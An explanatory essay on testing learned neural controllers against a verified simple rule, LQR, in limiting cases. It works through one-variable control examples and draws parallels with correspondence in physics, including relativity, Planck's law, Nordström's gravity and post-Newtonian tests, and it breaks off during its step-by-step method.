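# Correspondence-limit tests for learned controllers: checking a learned system against a verified simple rule in limiting cases

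## Learned controllers and the simple rules they can be checked against

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. Thermostats and autopilots both contain one. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand and kept them short. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, note that most feedback loops in practice still run on proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which sums the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each with its own weight. A learned controller does the same job with a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training. In conditions where a simple rule is provably right, the learned controller should act as that rule does, and a correspondence-limit test checks whether it does.

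The nanosatellite InnoCube has flown with both a learned controller and a simple rule. On October 30, 2025, a small neural network trained only in simulation turned it to a commanded orientation in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first such demonstration. That December, the team tested a refined version on seven consecutive turns, and it settled to within one degree on all three axes every time. The satellite's default controller, a proportional-derivative (PD) rule with hand-set weights, did so in three of seven turns. The comparison is loose because the mission never needed fine pointing and nobody had tuned the PD rule for it.

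The PD rule can be written on one line, but the network turns 39 inputs into three wheel torques through three layers of 64 units, and nobody can read a rule off its roughly ten thousand weights. The on-board software treats it as a black box. Djebko and colleagues added a "safety cage", a monitor that switches the controller off when wheel speed or rotation rate passes a limit, and they leave formal verification to future work. Close to the target orientation, though, the satellite turns slowly through small angles, and control theory provides a simple rule with a proof for that kind of motion.

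### The vocabulary, with a pole on a cart

In one control problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and a motor pushes the cart left or right along a track to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. These four numbers, together with the motor's future pushes, determine what happens next. The action is the motor's force. Feedback means that the action depends on the measured state, so the pole's lean affects the push, which in turn changes the lean. The cart, pole and controller together form the closed loop.

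An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The pole has two, hanging down and standing up, and without a controller it stays near only the hanging one after a small push. The gain is how much the action changes per unit change in the measured state, such as newtons of push per degree of lean. With several state variables and actions, the gain is a matrix of such numbers, called the Jacobian.

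An equilibrium has local asymptotic stability if the closed loop returns to it from every sufficiently small disturbance. LAAS-CNRS's *Stability Analysis* splits this into two requirements: states that start close must stay close, and they must converge to the equilibrium over time. The definition does not specify how small the disturbance must be. That depends on the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to the equilibrium. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives a one-variable example, dx/dt = −x + x³. Near zero, the cubic term is negligible and x decays to zero. Beyond ±1, the cubic term dominates and x diverges, so the region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. Multiplying the cubic term by 100 shrinks this interval to a tenth of its width but leaves the behaviour very close to zero unchanged.

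Rules for the cart and pole often work only in some states. Tedrake describes a controller that swings the pole up by adding energy to it. This controller brings the pole to the right energy but cannot hold it at the top, so a linear quadratic regulator has to take over near the upright position.

### The linear quadratic regulator in one variable

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear system with quadratic costs. "Linear" means that the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of state and action. "Quadratic" means that the cost to be kept low is built from their squares. A single variable is enough to show the whole derivation. Take the system

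dx/dt = x + u,

where x is the state and u the action. With u = 0 the state grows exponentially, as the angle of a falling pole does at first. Let the cost be x² + u² added up over all future time, which charges both for being off target and for pushing.

Suppose that the lowest achievable cost from state x is Px², for some number P still to be found. Along any motion of the system, Px² changes at the rate 2Px(x + u). Adding this rate to the running cost and completing the square gives

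x² + u² + 2Px(x + u) = (u + Px)² + (2P − P² + 1)x².

Now choose P so that the last bracket vanishes: 2P − P² + 1 = 0. This is the Riccati equation for the problem. Integrating what remains, for any action that eventually brings the state to zero from a start at x₀, gives

total cost = Px₀² + the integral of (u + Px)² over time.

The integral cannot be negative, and it is zero only if u = −Px at all times. The Riccati equation has two roots, 1 + √2 and 1 − √2. The positive root, P ≈ 2.414, gives the rule u = −2.414x and the closed loop dx/dt = −1.414x, so the state decays to zero from any start. The negative root would give u = 0.414x, and the state would grow without bound from any nonzero start. The cost formula holds only for actions that bring the state to zero, so it does not apply to the negative root.

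The University of Twente's *Linear Quadratic Control* extends the same argument to any number of variables. The rule is always a fixed gain times the state, u = −Kx, and at most one solution of the Riccati equation yields a stable closed loop. For an object that moves freely along a line, with position, velocity and force weighted equally, the optimal force is −1 times the position minus 1.732 times the velocity. This is a PD rule, and it is also a good approximation for each axis of a slowly turning satellite near its target.

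The proof assumes that the dynamics are exactly linear with known coefficients, that the controller sees the whole state without delay, and that the action can take any size. Recht shows in *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* that random disturbances raise the cost but leave the best rule unchanged, provided they average to zero and do not depend on earlier decisions. Recht also acknowledges that cost functions are made up. "Optimal" means optimal for the cost that somebody chose, and if they chose carelessly, the optimal rule can fail to stabilize the system. The University of Twente text points out that if the cost in the example were u² alone, the optimal rule would be to do nothing while the state grew without limit. A reference rule, the simple rule a learned controller is checked against, therefore needs its stability verified as well as its optimality.

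Real systems break the assumptions, so the rule holds only locally. The simplest case is a limit on force. If the action in the example is capped at 1 in either direction, the region of attraction shrinks from the whole line to the interval from −1 to 1, because outside that interval the drift is stronger than the largest permitted push. *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* (Gross, Maywald and colleagues) treats the same problem for a pendulum with a weak motor.

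Nonlinear dynamics have a similar effect. For the upright cart and pole, Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, linearises the equations of motion at the equilibrium and applies LQR to the result. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, state that the gain of the true optimal controller equals the LQR gain at the equilibrium. Farther from the equilibrium, LQR is no longer optimal, and it fails to stabilise some systems.

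### Two ways to train a controller

Engineers train networks in the hope of doing better than LQR away from the equilibrium. One way is to train the network to imitate computed optimal actions. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues draw random starting states and use a numerical solver to compute the best trajectory from each. The solver is too slow to run inside a fast control loop, but its trajectories provide a large set of states paired with their optimal actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the mean squared difference between its actions and the optimal ones, and a test on new starting states measures the remaining error. When the actions come from recorded demonstrations, often by a person, roboticists call the method behaviour cloning.

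The other training method, reinforcement learning, uses no target actions. The network acts in a simulator, a formula scores the result, and training adjusts the network's weights so that its actions earn higher total scores. For InnoCube, the formula gave a large reward for being within about one degree of the target, gave a moderate one for getting closer, and deducted points for moving away. The flight version trained for a billion simulated steps, on top of its predecessor's half a billion. The simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% so that the network would tolerate errors in the model.

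A low average error after imitation is weak evidence of stability. In the one-variable example, suppose a controller outputs exactly −2.414x whenever x is more than 0.1 from zero, and zero otherwise. If the test states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, its mean squared error is one thousandth of the mean squared optimal action, which would look like an excellent fit. Yet within 0.1 of zero the closed loop is dx/dt = x, so the state drifts outward to the edge of that band and never settles at its target. Correct actions near an equilibrium are small, so even a completely wrong gain there produces only small errors, which barely affect an average over the whole range. Networks that test well but fail to stabilise the system also occur in practice.

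Feedback adds a second difficulty. An error in the action alters the next state, possibly to one unlike anything in the training data, where the next error may be larger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the system and the expert are both stable, but any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This worst-case result assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, which an engineer who computes optimal actions from a model does know. Expert data that cover the states widely enough also prevent the exponential growth.

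Less extreme versions are easier to find. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studies robots whose learned commands pass through a PD loop, and bounds the chance of failure by the product of the error on held-out data and the loop's amplification, so ranking set-ups by error alone can put them in the wrong order. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors into simulated robots on twelve manipulation tasks and tracked the resulting deviation. It clearly shrank in only a few states, but the measurement was inconclusive for most states. Goyal describes stability as a property of the controller and the system together, so an error score for the controller alone cannot measure it.

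Reinforcement learning is somewhat better in this respect because it scores the controller in closed loop, so a controller that drifts off target gets a lower score. But the score is still an average over the states the simulator happened to visit.

### The test, and three claims it might support

A correspondence-limit test compares a learned controller with a reference rule that someone has proved or thoroughly verified in a limiting regime, meaning conditions approached as some quantity goes to zero or infinity. The controller passes if its behaviour approaches the rule's as conditions approach the limit.

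The name comes from the correspondence principle in physics, which places a similar requirement on new theories. For a controller that holds a system at an equilibrium, the limit is the distance from the equilibrium going to zero, and the reference rule is LQR. The actions of the learned controller and LQR both go to zero in this limit, so the test compares their gains instead. In the one-variable example, the learned controller's slope at zero should be −2.414.

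A pass might support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the controller is correct in the limit. Zero action and a slope of −2.414 at zero establish this directly, and local asymptotic stability follows. Any slope below −1 is enough for stability, because it outweighs the system's own drift. A controller with slope −2 would therefore fail an exact comparison but still return nearby states to zero.

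A stronger claim is that the controller is right throughout a neighbourhood of stated size around the limit. Compare u = −2.414x + x³ with u = −2.414x + 100x³. Both have the correct slope at zero and pass the test. The first brings the state back from any start within about 1.19 of the target, while the second does so only from within about 0.12. Distinguishing them requires more information, such as a bound on how quickly the controller's slope can change.

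A user generally wants to know whether the controller is right elsewhere, in the conditions that made a learned controller attractive. Both of these controllers drive the state off to infinity from a start at x = 1.5, and the slope at zero can't be used to predict this. The reference rule may also be unreliable there, since LQR can itself fail far from the equilibrium. A network that departs from LQR may therefore be making a mistake or the improvement its designers trained it for, and telling which requires another standard, such as optimal actions computed for those states.

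## What the record of physics shows about agreement in a limit

Physicists have checked new theories against old ones in limiting conditions for more than a century. Some theories passed the check and later failed under other conditions, so we can use the record to roughly judge how strongly a pass supports a theory.

### Two principles under one name

Niels Bohr introduced the phrase "correspondence principle" in 1920 for something narrower than the requirement that now carries the name. In his model of the atom, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom emits light when the electron jumps to a lower orbit, and the light's frequency equals the energy difference between the orbits divided by Planck's constant, h. In classical physics, the electron radiates all the time, at its orbital frequency and at any whole multiples of that frequency, called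 harmonics, that its motion contains.

In hydrogen, quantum theory and classical physics predict nearly the same frequencies of light when the orbit number n is large. The energy of orbit n is proportional to −1/n², which gives the frequency of the light emitted when an electron drops to the next lower orbit. For a drop from n = 2, this is three times the classical frequency of the starting orbit. It is 17% higher than the classical frequency for a drop from n = 10, and 1.5% higher from n = 100.

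Bohr also found a relation that holds for small n. For example, an electron can jump down two orbits only if its classical motion in the starting orbit contains the second harmonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr’s Correspondence Principle* illustrates this with a motion that has only a first and third harmonic. From n = 100, the electron can jump to orbits 99 and 97 but never to 98. Hydrogen's red line comes from a jump of one step and its green line from a jump of two. Bohr called the green line the octave of the red, although its frequency is only about 1.35 times as high.

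Historians disagree about which of these relations Bohr meant by his principle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree that he did not mean a general demand that quantum mechanics reproduce classical mechanics. When his collaborator Léon Rosenfeld suggested that reading, Bohr protested that such agreement was "not at all a principle" but "an obvious requirement for the theory".

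The version of the correspondence principle that matters for controllers is the one Max Born attributed to Bohr in a 1933 textbook, which requires quantum mechanics to pass over into classical mechanics for large masses and large orbits. Later textbooks vary the wording and the limit. In *The(?) Correspondence Principle*, Rynasiewicz (2013) asks whether each version serves as a theorem, an adequacy constraint, an inductive hypothesis or a heuristic. A correspondence-limit test treats the principle as an adequacy constraint, a condition that a candidate must meet to remain under consideration. The limit must still be chosen carefully. The physicist Richard Liboff pointed out in 1984 that for a particle in a box, the quantum and classical frequencies agree as Planck's constant h goes to zero but not as the quantum number n grows.

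### Post's formula

The philosopher of science Heinz Post extended the requirement to all theories in 1971. Any acceptable new theory, on his account, must turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor well. Post meant this both as a description of three hundred years of science and as a rule for scientists, who should consign a theory that breaks it to the "wastepaper basket". Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, a review of essays written in Post's honour, puts the principle into one line:

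S* = T(L|Q).

S is the older theory, and S* is the part of it that tests have confirmed. L is the new theory. Q is a condition that restricts L to the circumstances S* covers, and L|Q is L under that restriction. T is a translation, needed because the two theories may use different terms, or the same term with different meanings. The equality often holds only approximately.

In the controller test, S is LQR, and S* is LQR applied to states close enough to the equilibrium for the linear model to hold. L is the network, and Q restricts it to states near the equilibrium. T converts the network's inputs and outputs to the units LQR uses and extracts the network's gain.

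Hartmann notes that the extent of S* is only a conjecture at any given time, and that Post himself allowed it to shrink once the new theory arrived. LQR has an advantage here because a proof establishes where it is correct. But the proof applies to a model of the system, so measurements are still needed to determine how well the model fits the real machine.

### Kinetic energy: one limit and its first correction

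Special relativity and Newtonian mechanics make a convenient first example, because both formulas are short and exact. In relativity a body of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

E = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

where c is the speed of light. Newton's value is ½mv². Expanding the relativistic formula in powers of v/c gives

E = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + smaller terms).

In Post's notation, Q is the condition that v/c is small. T identifies the relativistic rest mass with Newton's mass and leaves out the body's rest energy, for which Newton's theory has no term. The 1 in the bracket gives the agreement in the limit, and ¾(v/c)² is the leading correction to the simple rule.

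| Speed as a fraction of c | Relativistic energy divided by Newton's | Limit plus first correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000075 | 1.000075 |
| 0.1 | 1.0076 | 1.0075 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 3.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 12.4 | 1.74 |

At a tenth of light speed, Newton's value for kinetic energy is about 0.75% too low. At a hundredth, the error is a hundred times smaller, because the correction scales with the square of the speed. This rate is worth checking too, since a wrong formula can come within 1% of Newton's at one speed by luck but is much less likely to approach Newton's at the right rate as the speed falls.

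At nine tenths of the speed of light, the true kinetic energy is 3.2 times Newton's value, and the first correction accounts for little more than a quarter of the difference. A formula can match both the low-speed limit and the first correction exactly and still be wrong at high speeds. One example is the made-up formula ½mv² × exp(¾(v/c)²). At the speed of light it gives 2.1 times Newton's value, but the true kinetic energy grows without bound as the speed approaches c.

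### Planck's law: two opposite limits

Some theories have to meet an older rule at each end of a range. Planck's law gives the energy that a hot body radiates at each frequency ν. At a fixed temperature T it depends only on x = hν/kT, the ratio of the energy of one quantum of light to the typical energy of thermal motion (k is Boltzmann's constant). Leaving out common factors, the law is

x³/(eˣ − 1).

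Physicists had two other formulas for the same quantity. The Rayleigh–Jeans law, x², comes from classical physics and holds for small x. Wien's law, x³e⁻ˣ, holds for large x. Planck pointed out in 1906 that his law leads to the classical one as h approaches zero, which makes x small, just as a low frequency or a high temperature does.

| x | Planck | Rayleigh–Jeans | Wien |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |
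| 2 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.0454 | 100 | 0.0454 |

Checking the second limit makes the test much stricter. Rayleigh–Jeans is 5% off at x = 0.1 and would pass a test at small x alone, but at x = 10 it is too high by a factor of about 2,200. Wien's law fails at small x. A formula that matches both limits has to change from one form to the other in between, and few short formulas can do so with large errors. For example, x²(1 + x)e⁻ˣ has no physical basis, but it has both limits right and is never more than 30% from Planck's law.

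But agreement at both ends is evidence for Planck's law in the middle largely because the formula is short. Multiplying it by 1 + 100x/(1 + x²), a factor that goes to 1 at both ends, gives a formula that still passes both tests but is 51 times too large at x = 1. Two limits restrict the values between them only when combined with an assumption about how simple or smooth the candidate is.

The right answer also need not lie between the two limiting rules, although it does for Planck's law. Take the one-variable system dx/dt = x + u again, where x is now the state and u the action, and let the cost be x² + ru², so that a larger r penalizes action more heavily. Completing the square as before gives the optimal rule u = −Kx with K = 1 + √(1 + 1/r). When r is very large, K approaches 2. When r is very small, K approaches 1/√r. At r = 1 these limiting rules give 2 and 1, but the right value is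 2.414. A network that took r as an input and blended the two rules at intermediate values would therefore be wrong at r = 1, even though it passed the tests in both limits.

### Nordström's theory of gravity

These examples use invented rivals. The history of gravity supplies real ones, which serious physicists proposed and defended.

After special relativity appeared in 1905, physicists needed a law of gravity compatible with it. Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, recounts how easy it seemed to find one. Henri Poincaré looked for a relativistic force law that gave Newton's law for bodies at rest, and found that more than one law met this condition. He then also required the smallest possible departures from Newton's law at low speeds, and more than one law still qualified. In 1908, Hermann Minkowski calculated how far the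 planets would deviate from Newton's predictions under his own law. The deviations were too small for astronomers to decide between his law and Newton's.

Between 1912 and 1914 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out a full theory of gravity, with Einstein contributing some of the decisive ideas. It describes gravity by a single number at each point of space and time, and it reduces to Newton's law when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Nordström checked it against the planets in 1914 and found that it predicted a backward turn of the long axis of the Earth's orbit of 0.0065 seconds of arc a year, which was very small beside the disturbances from other planets. He concluded that his theory was in the best agreement with experience. Norton considers that judgement entirely appropriate by the standards of 1914.

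The standards for theories of gravity changed in November 1915, when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known of since 1859. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, advances by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. Max von Laue, who was sympathetic to Nordström's theory, reviewed that theory in 1917 and reported that it moves the perihelion in the wrong direction.

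Nordström's theory also fails on light. In general relativity, a ray that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, while in Nordström's theory it does not bend at all. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein note that an eclipse expedition then in preparation could therefore have decided between the two theories. Arthur Eddington and his co-workers observed the bending after the First World War, with an accuracy of only about 30%, which was enough to distinguish 1.75 seconds of arc from zero.

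Narlikar and Padmanabhan (1985) extended Newtonian gravity by treating the energy of the gravitational field as a source of gravity. In their version, Mercury's perihelion shifts too little, and light, as in Nordström's theory, travels straight.

A theory of gravity without the Newtonian limit would have contradicted two centuries of successful planetary astronomy, so a correct theory must have that limit. Nordström's theory had it but was still wrong about Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory predicts almost correctly.

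### Comparing theories by their first corrections

Nordström's theory and Einstein's agree in the Newtonian limit but differ in the first correction to it. Starting in the 1960s, physicists developed the parametrised post-Newtonian framework as a general way to make such comparisons. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (Will, 2014) describes the framework in full.

The framework covers metric theories, in which gravity acts on matter and light only through the metric, the quantity that fixes time intervals and distances. For weak gravity and slow motion, nearly all such theories have a metric of the same form. Its main terms are

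time part: −1 + 2U − 2βU²

space part: 1 + 2γU

where U is the Newtonian gravitational potential divided by c², a number below 0.00001 everywhere in the solar system. The term 2U yields Newton's law and is common to all the theories. They differ in coefficients such as γ, which measures how much a given mass curves space, and β, which measures how far the gravity of several masses departs from a simple sum. The complete framework has ten such parameters. In general relativity γ and β both equal 1 and the other eight are zero.

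The parameters γ and β determine measurable effects. Light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds, and Mercury's perihelion advances by 42.98 × (2 + 2γ − β)/3 arcseconds per century.

The same formulas apply to Nordström's theory. Its metric is that of empty space multiplied by the square of a single function, which outside the Sun is 1 − U. Comparing the square, 1 − 2U + U², with the general form gives γ = −1 and β = ½. With these values, light does not bend, and Mercury's perihelion moves backwards by about 7 arcseconds per century, minus one sixth of Einstein's value. For the Earth, the same fraction gives a backward shift of 0.0064 arcseconds a year, close to the figure Nordström calculated in 1914.

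| Theory | γ | β | Light bending (seconds of arc) | Mercury (seconds of arc per century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 43.0 |
| Brans–Dicke, ω = 5 | 0.857 | 1 | 1.63 | 38.9 |
| Nordström | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −7.2 |

The theory in the middle row adds a second field to general relativity, and the field's effects weaken as an adjustable constant, ω, increases. Radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft that passed near the Sun in 2002 gave γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. According to Will, this result requires ω to exceed 40,000, and at such values the theory is almost the same as general relativity. For β, *Classical tests of New General Relativity* (2026) quotes a bound of β − 1 = (−4.5 ± 5.6) × 10⁻⁵.

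The BepiColombo mission to Mercury continues this work. It aims to measure γ to within a few parts in a million, according to *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025). *Post-Newtonian accelerations of a Mercury orbiter* (2026) describes the framework as still the standard one for such tests.

A controller has a first correction too. For the system dx/dt = x + x³ + u, with the original cost x² + u², the optimal action near zero is −2.414x − 1.707x³, plus smaller terms. LQR gives the first coefficient, and the second follows from the same optimality condition. Two networks could both have the slope −2.414 but have cubic coefficients of −1.707 and +1. Measuring how each departs from LQR at small distances from zero would distinguish them, even though their slopes are the same.

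Even this finer comparison does not show that two theories agree in strong gravity. Will describes theories that are almost identical to general relativity in weak gravity today but could differ from it significantly inside neutron stars, where U is around 0.2. To rule out such differences, physicists time the pulses of neutron stars in close orbits rather than relying on solar-system agreement. Many alternative theories have failed this test because they predict the wrong loss of energy to gravitational waves. Limits can also be singular, meaning that behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour arbitrarily close to it. For example, the simplest theory that gives the carrier of gravity a mass predicts the wrong orbit for Mercury, however small that mass is.

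### Objections to Post's principle

Hartmann reports several objections to Post that bear on controllers as well as theories. One concerns the claim by followers of Thomas Kuhn that a new theory usually gives up some of what the old one could explain. Post claimed that the historical record showed no such losses in the well-confirmed part of the old theory. Hartmann answers that Post looked at the record from the winner's side, and that from the "loser's perspective" the old theory had successes that the new one cannot match.

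Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, defends Post by distinguishing losses that matter from those that don't. He grants that one can always find some theorem or explanation with no exact counterpart in the later theory. Copernicus, for example, dropped the equant, a device that Ptolemy had used to let planets move at uneven speeds. But Copernicus kept the method of adding circular motions together, which survives today as Fourier analysis. Physics later dropped the nineteenth-century ether too, but Saunders argues that this lost no successful explanation, because nobody had ever derived Maxwell's equations for empty space from the mechanics of an ether.

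Hartmann finds this defence somewhat too easy, because it declares insignificant whatever fails to correspond. The complaint is fair, and a tester of controllers can avoid it by deciding in advance which properties of the reference rule must survive. For instance, u = −2.414x + x³ has the same gain as LQR at x = 0 but, unlike LQR, doesn't return the state to zero from every starting point. Whether this matters depends on how far from zero the state will ever stray, which the engineer should settle before seeing the results.

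Hans Radder, another philosopher of science, raised a different problem. The equation E = mc², for the energy of a body at rest, does not contain the speed, so it stays the same when v/c goes to zero, and no equation of Newtonian mechanics corresponds to it. Not all of the new theory turns into the old one, even in the standard example of correspondence.

This only slightly weakens the limit as a test, since Newton's confirmed results still come out right. But it shows that a new theory can have content in the limiting regime that can't be checked against the old one. The same is often true of networks. InnoCube's network, for example, takes inputs beyond the orientation error and rotation rate that a PD rule uses. Comparing the two on orientation and rate doesn't show how the network responds to its other inputs, even at the target.

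Quantum mechanics was the only counterexample Post found to his principle in the history of science, even though its relation to classical mechanics had inspired the principle. He judged that quantum mechanics does not reduce to classical mechanics in the required way. Rather than give up the principle, he thought the theory was incomplete and could not yet count as the successor to classical mechanics. Hartmann observes that this comes close to discarding the best theory we have.

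Others avoid the conclusion. Radder holds that the principle does apply to quantum mechanics and stresses the correspondences that exist. Nancy Cartwright doubts that the two theories describe the same phenomena, in which case there would be nothing to compare.

Post's verdict is hard to accept, given how well quantum mechanics has done in experiments. If such a successful theory fails a test, the test may have the wrong S*, Q or T. A controller's failure is likewise a reason to look for the cause, which may be a reference rule applied outside its regime or a mistake in units.

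Hartmann concludes that no single principle covers the record. He lists seven kinds of correspondence, including shared terms, numbers, laws, models and mathematical structures. For example, Bohr's early model and modern quantum mechanics give the same numbers for the hydrogen spectrum from very different assumptions. A correspondence-limit test compares actions and gains, so it establishes only that the numbers agree. The network may compute them in a way that has nothing in common with LQR.

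### A short theory and a flexible network

Passing a limit test is stronger evidence for general relativity than for a network. A physical theory is a short set of equations that must hold everywhere. Will points out that general relativity has no adjustable constant except Newton's G, if one ignores the cosmological constant, which has negligible effects on the scale of the solar system. Measuring G in a laboratory fixes the Newtonian limit, and the theory then predicts the 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury and the 1.75 arcseconds for light without further adjustment. Because the same equations apply at a neutron star, agreement with these measurements is also evidence for the theory there. By the same reasoning, a failure at Mercury was enough to reject Nordström's theory as a whole.

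Agreement in a limit is weaker evidence for more flexible theories. The f(R) theories, for example, leave a whole function unspecified. Will notes that, with modest fine tuning, many of them can satisfy the standard solar-system tests and still behave quite differently from general relativity on cosmic scales.

A network is far more flexible than that. No law requires the weights that matter near the target to determine the action far from it. A common building block of networks outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then rises in a straight line. Add ten times such a unit, with its threshold at x = 1, to the correct rule for dx/dt = x + u:

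u = −2.414x + 10 × max(0, x − 1).

The extra unit changes nothing below x = 1. The slope and all higher-order corrections at zero are still exactly right, so no measurement near zero can reveal the unit. At x = 1.5, the action is +1.38 instead of −3.62, and the state diverges. In a trained network, the weight on that unit would depend on how training handled states beyond 1.

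## How to run the test on a controller, step by step

Researchers in several fields check complicated models against simple cases with known answers, but they have no common name for this. Density functional theory computes a molecule's energy from its electron density, and its practitioners speak of "exact conditions" that an approximate formula should satisfy. *Examining the Impact of Local Condition Violations on Energy Computations in DFT* (2024) looks at how well nine such formulas satisfy them. Engineers who write simulation software call such checks "code verification", which *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) defines as establishing that a program can reproduce known idealised solutions.

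*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) reports tests of the forecasting network Pangu-Weather on four classical problems that do not resemble its training data. With a steady source of heat added in the tropics, the network produced the response that textbook theory predicts. *Egan's Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "Egan's Law" to mean the demand that new models reproduce old ones wherever the old ones worked, and asks whether it can be made into a theorem. One reply points out that it sounds like the correspondence principle.

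### Recht's Linearization Principle

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the "Linearization Principle", which Benjamin Recht proposed in a 2018 blog post of the same name. He argues that a learning algorithm that "does crazy things" on linear models will also do them on complex nonlinear ones. He calls good behaviour on linear models "a necessary bar to clear", but not a sufficient one, and compares it to solving 2SAT, a simpler version of the logic problem 3SAT. A 3SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. In 2SAT each condition has only two variables, and fast methods exist. A supposed 3SAT solver that is very slow on 2SAT has something wrong with it, but one that solves 2SAT quickly may still fail on 3SAT.

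For control, Recht's simple problem is LQR. He defends the choice in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), arguing that many systems are nearly linear over the range where they operate and that engineers work very hard to make them so. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) adds the practical reason that anyone can compute the lowest achievable cost and see how far a method's cost is above it.

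Recht's principle tests a learning method by training a controller from scratch on a linear system and comparing the result with LQR. A correspondence-limit test instead takes one trained controller, leaves its weights unchanged, and checks how it acts in a limiting regime of the system it was trained for. The two tests can disagree. An algorithm that reliably finds the LQR gain for dx/dt = x + u may still produce a network with the wrong gain on a nonlinear system, where the network also has to fit much larger actions far from zero. A network may also pass even though the algorithm that produced it fails in most runs. The type of function used for the controller matters too. *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) reports that gradient training on LQR can get stuck in local minima once the controller may be piecewise linear.

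The principle is a rule of thumb about methods, and Recht says only that it "tends to be the case". The claim about a single controller is firmer, because where LQR is proven to be the unique optimum, any controller that acts differently there is not optimal.

### An example with a known optimum

Take the system

dx/dt = x + x³ + u,

with the cost x² + u² added up over all future time. The cubic term pushes the state away from zero, and much harder at large x than at small x. The optimal controller follows from the same steps as LQR. Let V(x) be the lowest achievable cost from state x, and V′ its slope. Along any motion, V changes at the rate V′(x + x³ + u). Adding this to the running cost and completing the square gives

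x² + u² + V′(x + x³ + u) = (u + ½V′)² + x² + V′(x + x³) − ¼V′².

For LQR, a suitable number P made the leftover terms vanish. Here a suitable function V′ does so. The leftover terms form a quadratic equation in ½V′, with the solutions

½V′ = (x + x³) ± √((x + x³)² + x²).

The cost V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so V′ must have the same sign as x, which settles the choice of root. The best action makes the square vanish, so u = −½V′, or

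u* = −(x + x³) − x√((1 + x²)² + 1).

The closed loop is then dx/dt = −x√((1 + x²)² + 1), and the state returns to zero from every start.

The condition on V′ is the one-variable case of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Corbin and Kramer (2026), in *Nonlinear Feedback Control in High Dimensions using the Polynomial-Polynomial Regulator*, note that solving this equation by formula is generally not feasible. This example can be solved by formula, so it is useful for seeing what the test can detect.

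Suppose that training has produced one of two imperfect controllers:

A: u = −2.414x

B: u = −2.414x + x³

A is LQR itself. Both have the same slope at zero as u*. Under A the closed loop is dx/dt = −1.414x + x³, so the state returns only from |x| below 1.189. Under B it is dx/dt = −1.414x + 2x³, and the limit is 0.841. (The formula for B held states out to 1.19 in the system without the cubic term. A region of attraction belongs to the controller and the system together.)

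### Choosing the limit

The tester first chooses a quantity and the value it should approach. In the example, the state x goes to zero. Limits in the state are convenient because anyone can test them on a finished network by feeding it small deviations.

Other limits come from the problem itself. For example, a trading rule should approach the rule for trading without costs as trading costs go to zero. A controller for noisy or delayed measurements has a simpler counterpart for measurements without noise or delay. In a game such as chess, exhaustive computation gives the best move when few pieces remain.

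The example has a limit of this kind if we give the cubic term an adjustable strength ε, as in dx/dt = x + εx³ + u. At ε = 0 the system is linear, and LQR is optimal at every x instead of only near zero. The optimal action's relative departure from LQR depends only on εx², so it is about 0.7% both at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.04 and at x = 0.1 with ε = 1.

The controller needs some way to detect the change in ε. A network trained at ε = 1 without ε as an input will give the same action at x = 0.5 whatever ε is, so its disagreement with LQR at ε = 0 is not a fault. The tester could retrain it for each value of ε, but that would test the learning method rather than the controller.

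### Stating and checking the reference rule

The next step is to write down the reference rule, the equations and cost for which it has been verified, and whether the proof covers stability, optimality or both. For the example, the entry would be "u = −2.414x; optimal and stabilising for dx/dt = x + u with cost x² + u²".

The reference also needs to be checked, because every verdict depends on it. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which judges networks against a conventional fluid solver, makes this point and first runs the solver on an artificial problem with a known answer. For LQR, the tester can put the gain back into the Riccati equation and simulate the closed loop. These checks catch ordinary mistakes, such as applying a gain in newtons per degree to an angle in radians, which is off by a factor of 57.

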